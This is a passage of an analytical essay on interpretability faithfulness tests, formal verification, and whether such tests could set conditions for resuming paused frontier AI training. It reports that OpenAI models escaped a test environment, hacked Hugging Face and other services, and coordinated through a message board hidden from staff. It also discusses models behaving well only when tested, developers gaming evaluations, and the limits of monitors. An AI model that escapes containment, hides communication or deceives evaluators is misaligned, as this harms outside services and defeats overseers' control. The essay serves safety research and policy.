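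*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) dealt with MLPs, which the original models lacked. Checking an MLP on every input takes steps proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The researchers aimed for a bound that could be computed in about as many steps as the number of inputs plus the number of weights. With 10,000 inputs and 65,536 weights, that would be about 76,000 steps instead of 655 million. They could get close because the MLP they studied approximately computes an integral, so they could describe many neurons at once as steps in the same sum.

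In all of this work, people had to devise the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate them automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one shared set of features. The bound grows from layer to layer:

error at layer ℓ ≤ K × (error at layer ℓ − 1) + new error at layer ℓ

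K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of twelve layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 41, even if the layers added no new errors. The researchers got meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the model as a whole. They expect better ways of splitting up the computation to reduce the error.

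Even a short proof about a frontier model would cover only what someone had defined precisely. "The output is the largest number" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to do the same for "the model doesn't deceive its users".

### Guarantees against an adversary

Other researchers have used formal verification to test a narrower property, whether an explanation still holds when the input changes slightly. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks in two ways. An ordinary search tested each circuit on sample images. The other used a verifier, a program that can prove a property for every point in a continuous region, and kept only circuits whose outputs stayed close to the full network's for all small changes to those images.

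Only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits from the ordinary search held up across the whole region, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits all held up, as the method guarantees, and were only slightly larger. But on one set of small photographs, the verified search averaged about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary search. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers remain limited for the most advanced models.

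In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to the autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models. They first compared the 20 most active features on a sentence before and after changing its wording. In GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap between the two sets to 0.37, equivalent to sharing about 11 of the 20 features. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13, or about 5 of the 20. Most other models did better, but none kept an average overlap above 0.54 after a full rephrasing.

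Some of this change may come from the model itself. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated an upper limit on how far the reconstruction could be from the real activations anywhere in a region around each sentence. Retraining the autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced this limit by about 90 percent at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features could be proven to survive every change in the region. They had to treat each layer separately because their verifiers can't yet trace a set of inputs through an entire language model.

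### A candidate standard

No single score can show that a model is understood, but a combination of tests might support a more limited claim. The standard below is drawn from the work described so far, and nobody seems to have applied all of it to any one model. Barez and colleagues propose a similar framework, in which researchers report faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal evidence and usefulness to people, not just whichever looks best.

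| Requirement | What a laboratory would do | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed in advance | Publish the list of behaviours, the explanations, the predictions and the pass marks before testing | Mahale fixed an analysis plan for GPT-2 small; Anthropic fixed its feature labels before intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Several ablations | Repeat each test with different replacement values and report the lowest score | Miller and colleagues, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters |
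| Null baselines | Compare each explanation with random circuits and with the same analysis of a random network | Shi and colleagues, on GPT-2 small and toy models; Heap and colleagues used random weights in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Errors reproduced | Check agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets wrong | Zhang and colleagues, on GPT-2 small and some larger models, including Gemma-2 2B |
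| Adversarial inputs | Have another team search for prompts where the explanation fails, and prove bounds where possible | Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for failures in GPT-2 small; Hadad and colleagues proved bounds for small image networks |
| Calibration on known mechanisms | Run the same tests on models whose mechanisms are known, with true and false explanations | Gupta and colleagues built 86 tiny transformers that could serve for this |

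For the first requirement, a laboratory could measure an explanation's usefulness as Barez and colleagues suggest, by testing how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it.

The null baseline should match the claim being tested. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can use a fully random network, a network with a single block reset, or a checkpoint from partway through training. For example, if an explanation of how a model refuses dangerous requests fits just as well at a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse, it can't explain the refusals.

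A laboratory should report each test's result separately, because a good average can't make up for failing against an adversary. But requiring an explanation to pass every test makes it more likely that a correct one will be rejected. If each of six tests wrongly rejects a correct explanation 5 percent of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a correct explanation will fail at least one test 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Laboratories would need to allow for this when they set the pass marks, and to set them before seeing the results so that they couldn't loosen whichever test their explanation had failed.

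The best way to choose the pass marks is to use models whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers could run the tests on the true explanation of each model and on several similar but false ones, then look for marks that separate the true from the false. With 86 models and one false explanation for each, rejecting every false explanation would show only that the standard passes fewer than about 3.4 percent of such explanations, at 95 percent confidence. Adding models would help more than adding false explanations per model, because a weakness in the tests may affect all the explanations of the same model. Pass marks that work on these simple models might be too lenient or too strict for a large language model.

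## Could such a test decide when paused training resumes?

Anyone who halts frontier training also needs a rule for restarting it. One proposal is that a developer may resume once it passes a test of how well it understands the models it already has. The argument has four premises:

1. Understanding a model makes further training less risky.
2. Faithfulness scores, or a set of tests built around them, measure understanding.
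3. A regulator or auditor can verify the results.
4. Someone can set the pass mark before testing begins.

### The case for testing understanding

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for tests of understanding in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Hubinger thinks behavioural tests work fairly well for capabilities. If developers train a model directly on a dangerous task and it still does badly, it probably can't do the task. But a model with harmful aims could easily behave well during a test of its aims. Anyone checking for deception faces a capable adversary, and Hubinger suspects that detecting deception may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive.

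Hubinger would therefore test the developer's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model it got and why, and the requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. A follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, similarly argues that behavioural tests may be enough for capabilities, but that judging alignment probably requires looking at the mechanism.

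Hubinger also expects the public to find this reasonable, because deploying powerful systems without understanding them is far from normal in other industries. That is overstated, since regulators sometimes approve a medicine based on clinical trials when nobody knows how the medicine works. But a medicine can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial ends, so the comparison gives little reason to rely on behavioural tests for AI.

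Hubinger didn't claim to have a suitable test, and called the lack of one a major obstacle. Causal scrubbing isn't enough by itself, because the empty claim that the whole model matters gets a perfect score. Testing whether developers can predict their model's behavior in new situations would come closer to answering what people want to know. But developers who predict ordinary cases correctly may still be wrong about the dangerous one, which testers may be unable to stage. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of a number so large that nobody can factor it. Testers couldn't supply those factors, so they would never see how the model responds to them.

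The IOI circuits fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. A regulator would care most about errors, so this is a further reason to doubt that faithfulness measures the right kind of understanding.

Circuit tests also leave out half of what Hubinger asked for, because they examine a network as it stands and don't show why training produced it. This is a serious gap in a rule about resuming training, because the danger comes from a model that doesn't exist yet. Even a perfect explanation of today's model might stop being true after another month of training. An auditor would have to repeat the tests during the run, and could treat a sudden drop in an explanation's score as a warning that the mechanism had changed. Used this way, the tests would be more useful for monitoring training than for deciding whether to resume it.

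### Who decides, and by what rule

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for stopping and restarting. The plan is based on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, though Alaga and Schuett say other kinds could trigger the same steps. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models. The developer then contains the model, investigates why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

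Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming training higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a trivial improvement might be enough to restart a run that had just failed.

They consider leaving the decision to each developer, to the developers together, to an auditor, or to a regulator. They like purely voluntary pausing least. A shared auditor seems particularly promising to them. Several developers would agree beforehand to resume only with its permission. Commercial interests could distort the result in either direction. A paused developer loses money and so wants to pass the test, while a company that is behind might want its rivals to fail so that it can catch up.

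*Coordinated pausing* casts doubt on a fixed pass mark. Alaga and Schuett expect that someone will need discretion to judge each case as a whole, including its social and organisational side. But discretion lets a developer or a friendly auditor relax the standard once the results are in. A compromise is to make the pass mark a minimum requirement. Failing would block the run, while passing would only allow the auditor to consider the rest of the evidence.

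Interpretability research is faster now than it was in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett thought it too slow to be practical during a pause. A successful attribution graph usually takes an hour or two. If each prompt took that long, a random sample of 3,000 would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours, or about three to five weeks for a team of 30. AI agents, which already write descriptions of neurons, might do it sooner, but the auditor would then have to check their work.

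The labour is therefore affordable, but a bigger problem is that more staff wouldn't help with the roughly three quarters of prompts on which Anthropic's team got no satisfying insight. The auditor would also need the model's weights, enough computing power to run the interventions, and people who could judge whether a convincing explanation was also a good one.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's pause in training shows what a developer currently counts as evidence. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

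Separately, OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even one the company doesn't plan to deploy.

OpenAI announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.) The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment".

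The statement doesn't mention circuits or any measure of how faithful an explanation is to the model. The nearest thing is a set of activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When a classifier raises a concern, more powerful automated systems examine what the model did and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers.

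These classifiers have the same limitation as probes, but it matters less for an alarm than for an explanation. A detector that reliably goes off before an attack is useful even if nobody knows what the signal does inside the model. But detectors not going off is weak evidence of alignment unless someone has shown that they would catch the kinds of misbehaviour that matter.

In September OpenAI published more general guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which say that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aspiration is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about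 aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest description of OpenAI's training safety guidelines from outside the company. The documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run.

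After a serious incident, researchers should also use ablation or resampling experiments to find the root cause. These experiments are about how training produced the misbehaviour, so they come closer than the ablations that test a circuit to answering Hubinger's question about why a developer got the model it did.

OpenAI announced on October 23, 66 days after the August statement, that it had resumed training its most advanced models, presumably including the run it had held back. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the restart to tighter security and a ban on internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments that its strongest models had tried to break out of. Those models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between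 tasks that should have been isolated.

The hold began with a call for evidence of alignment, but the published case for ending it was mainly about containment. That may be reasonable for the training run itself. The July incident happened partly because models could reach systems they shouldn't have, and engineers can close those routes without explaining the models' circuits. Containment does much less to show how a model will behave after release, when customers give it internet access and real work. If researchers could produce a tested explanation, it would be most valuable for predicting that behavior.

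OpenAI has since proposed shared standards for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A summary of it, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), explains that perplexity would help determine when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity is another way to express the loss on text (a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of e³, or about 20). The first check would then test how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what evidence would be enough to pass the check.

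Perplexity is easy to measure, so it can help decide when to examine a model more closely. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to continue training is much harder, and a faithfulness condition is an attempt to base that decision on a number too.

### Passing without understanding

Alaga and Schuett warn that developers might run evaluations in ways that keep their models on the right side of a threshold, with or without meaning to. They connect this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Faithfulness tests are unusually exposed to this because they involve so many choices:

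| What the developer chooses | How the choice could raise the score | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Divide easy behaviours into many small ones and count each as explained | An outside group writes the list and weights it by possible harm |
| Ablation | Try several replacement values and report the one that does least damage | The auditor runs several and counts the lowest score |
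| Baseline | Compare the explanation with a model so badly damaged that almost anything looks good | The rules fix the baseline, and the auditor also reports how weak a model would predict equally well |
| Map from activations to variables | Train a map so flexible that it learns the task itself | The auditor tries the same kind of map on an untrained network and on unfamiliar kinds of prompt |

A developer who keeps trying is likely to pass eventually, even without intending to cheat. Suppose a worthless explanation has a 5 percent chance of passing one version of the test. If the developer tries 20 independent versions and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real versions of a test overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but Mahale's grid of published settings shows how many there are to choose from. To prevent this, developers would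 have to register every attempt, or the auditor would have to run the test once on settings that the developer didn't pick.

A developer could get an impressive number more easily with an attribution graph. Because of the error terms, the developer could truthfully report a 100 percent match even if the graph explained very little. A rule would have to count everything that passes through an error term as unexplained.

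A developer could also, more subtly, change the model instead of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers to pass interchange interventions for algorithms they had chosen in advance. A developer could similarly reward a large model when its activations fit the official explanation on the kinds of prompt the auditor uses. This would be an improvement if it made the whole model simpler. But it might simplify the mechanism only on those prompts, while a different mechanism produced the model's behavior on others. Nobody has shown that such training would work on a frontier model. The rules could forbid training a model to pass the test, and the auditor could keep some prompts secret and compare the scores on those with the scores on prompts the developer had seen.

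Secret prompts help only with behaviours the auditor thinks of testing, and they would not reveal a behaviour triggered by a signal nobody can produce.

### Three ways to use the evidence

Hubinger comes closest to making the test compulsory. A requirement would direct much money and talent towards understanding models, which companies might otherwise neglect in favour of work with a quicker return. It might, for example, reverse the recent shift at two leading teams, which gave complete explanations less priority. But Hubinger fears that a poor behavioural test could become synonymous with safety, leaving developers little reason to do more. The same could happen with a poor test of understanding. If the law defined an understood model as one with an explanation accounting for 90 percent of the loss on a list of harmless tasks, companies would work on reaching that figure.

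Others would make interpretability one part of a wider safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as a way to make other safeguards more effective, including training methods, monitoring and access controls. Together, those safeguards could support a safety case.

In such a case, a circuit explanation would support a specific claim, such as a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks whether or not it identifies the request as a test. Researchers could suppress the features that seem to represent being tested and check that the refusals continue. If the refusals stopped, that would cast doubt on the claim, whatever the model's average faithfulness score. Continued refusals would strengthen it, though another part of the model might still detect the test.

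In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a legal requirement premature because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability when they test models. Disclosure is easier to put into practice than a fixed score, but it depends heavily on the people who judge the case. A developer could report only the explanations that had worked, and reviewers might not notice. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is a sensible precaution, but its author works for the company that wants to train the model.

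Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and Shlegeris would judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks. A condition for resuming training could be that the developer finds harmful behaviours an auditor has secretly trained into copies of the model. The result would be easy to understand, and the developer couldn't improve it by choosing a generous baseline.

Passing such a test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. A developer that found all 20 of 20 planted behaviours could claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that its methods miss fewer than about 14 percent of behaviours like those (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Behaviours that arise during ordinary training may also be harder to find than ones an auditor has recently added. Hubinger saw the same problem in testing predictions, since success on the cases people can set up may not transfer to the ones they fear. Even so, failure to find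 the planted behaviours would be a very good reason not to trust a developer's claim that the model contains nothing dangerous.

### A condition that nobody can meet

A developer could fairly object that a demanding faithfulness condition amounts to a permanent ban. No one has a tested explanation of more than a small part of what a frontier model does, and no one knows when that will change, so training would stop indefinitely. The politicians who voted for the rule might believe they had only asked for a safety check. The ban would also not reach every developer, and Alaga and Schuett point out that a single developer who doesn't take part could be enough to cause severe harm.

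The natural reply is that caution requires this, because the difficulty of showing that a training run is safe is no reason to let a company go ahead without showing it. On this view, the length of the halt depends on how quickly researchers learn to explain models, not on the rule, and companies that want to resume would have good reason to pay for the research.

The reply is a persuasive argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't establish that they should have to provide this particular proof. An explanation can score high on faithfulness even if the model contains a dangerous mechanism that the test never touched, so a company could meet the condition without showing that its run is safe. A company could also fail the condition despite having good evidence of safety, because nobody can explain a harmless ability such as writing poetry. That evidence might be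 that the model is well contained and no more capable than its predecessors. Someone who thinks training is too dangerous to continue can argue openly for a halt on those grounds, without relying on a score.

A narrower condition would avoid much of this. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain what led its models to attack and to predict which new test situations would lead them to attack again. An auditor could check those predictions in fresh scenarios, then change the activations named in the explanation and see whether the attacks stopped. Even if OpenAI failed, the regulator would learn something about the danger that had caused the pause. The condition wouldn't cover harmful behaviour that the models hadn't yet shown, so the regulator would also need containment and monitoring.
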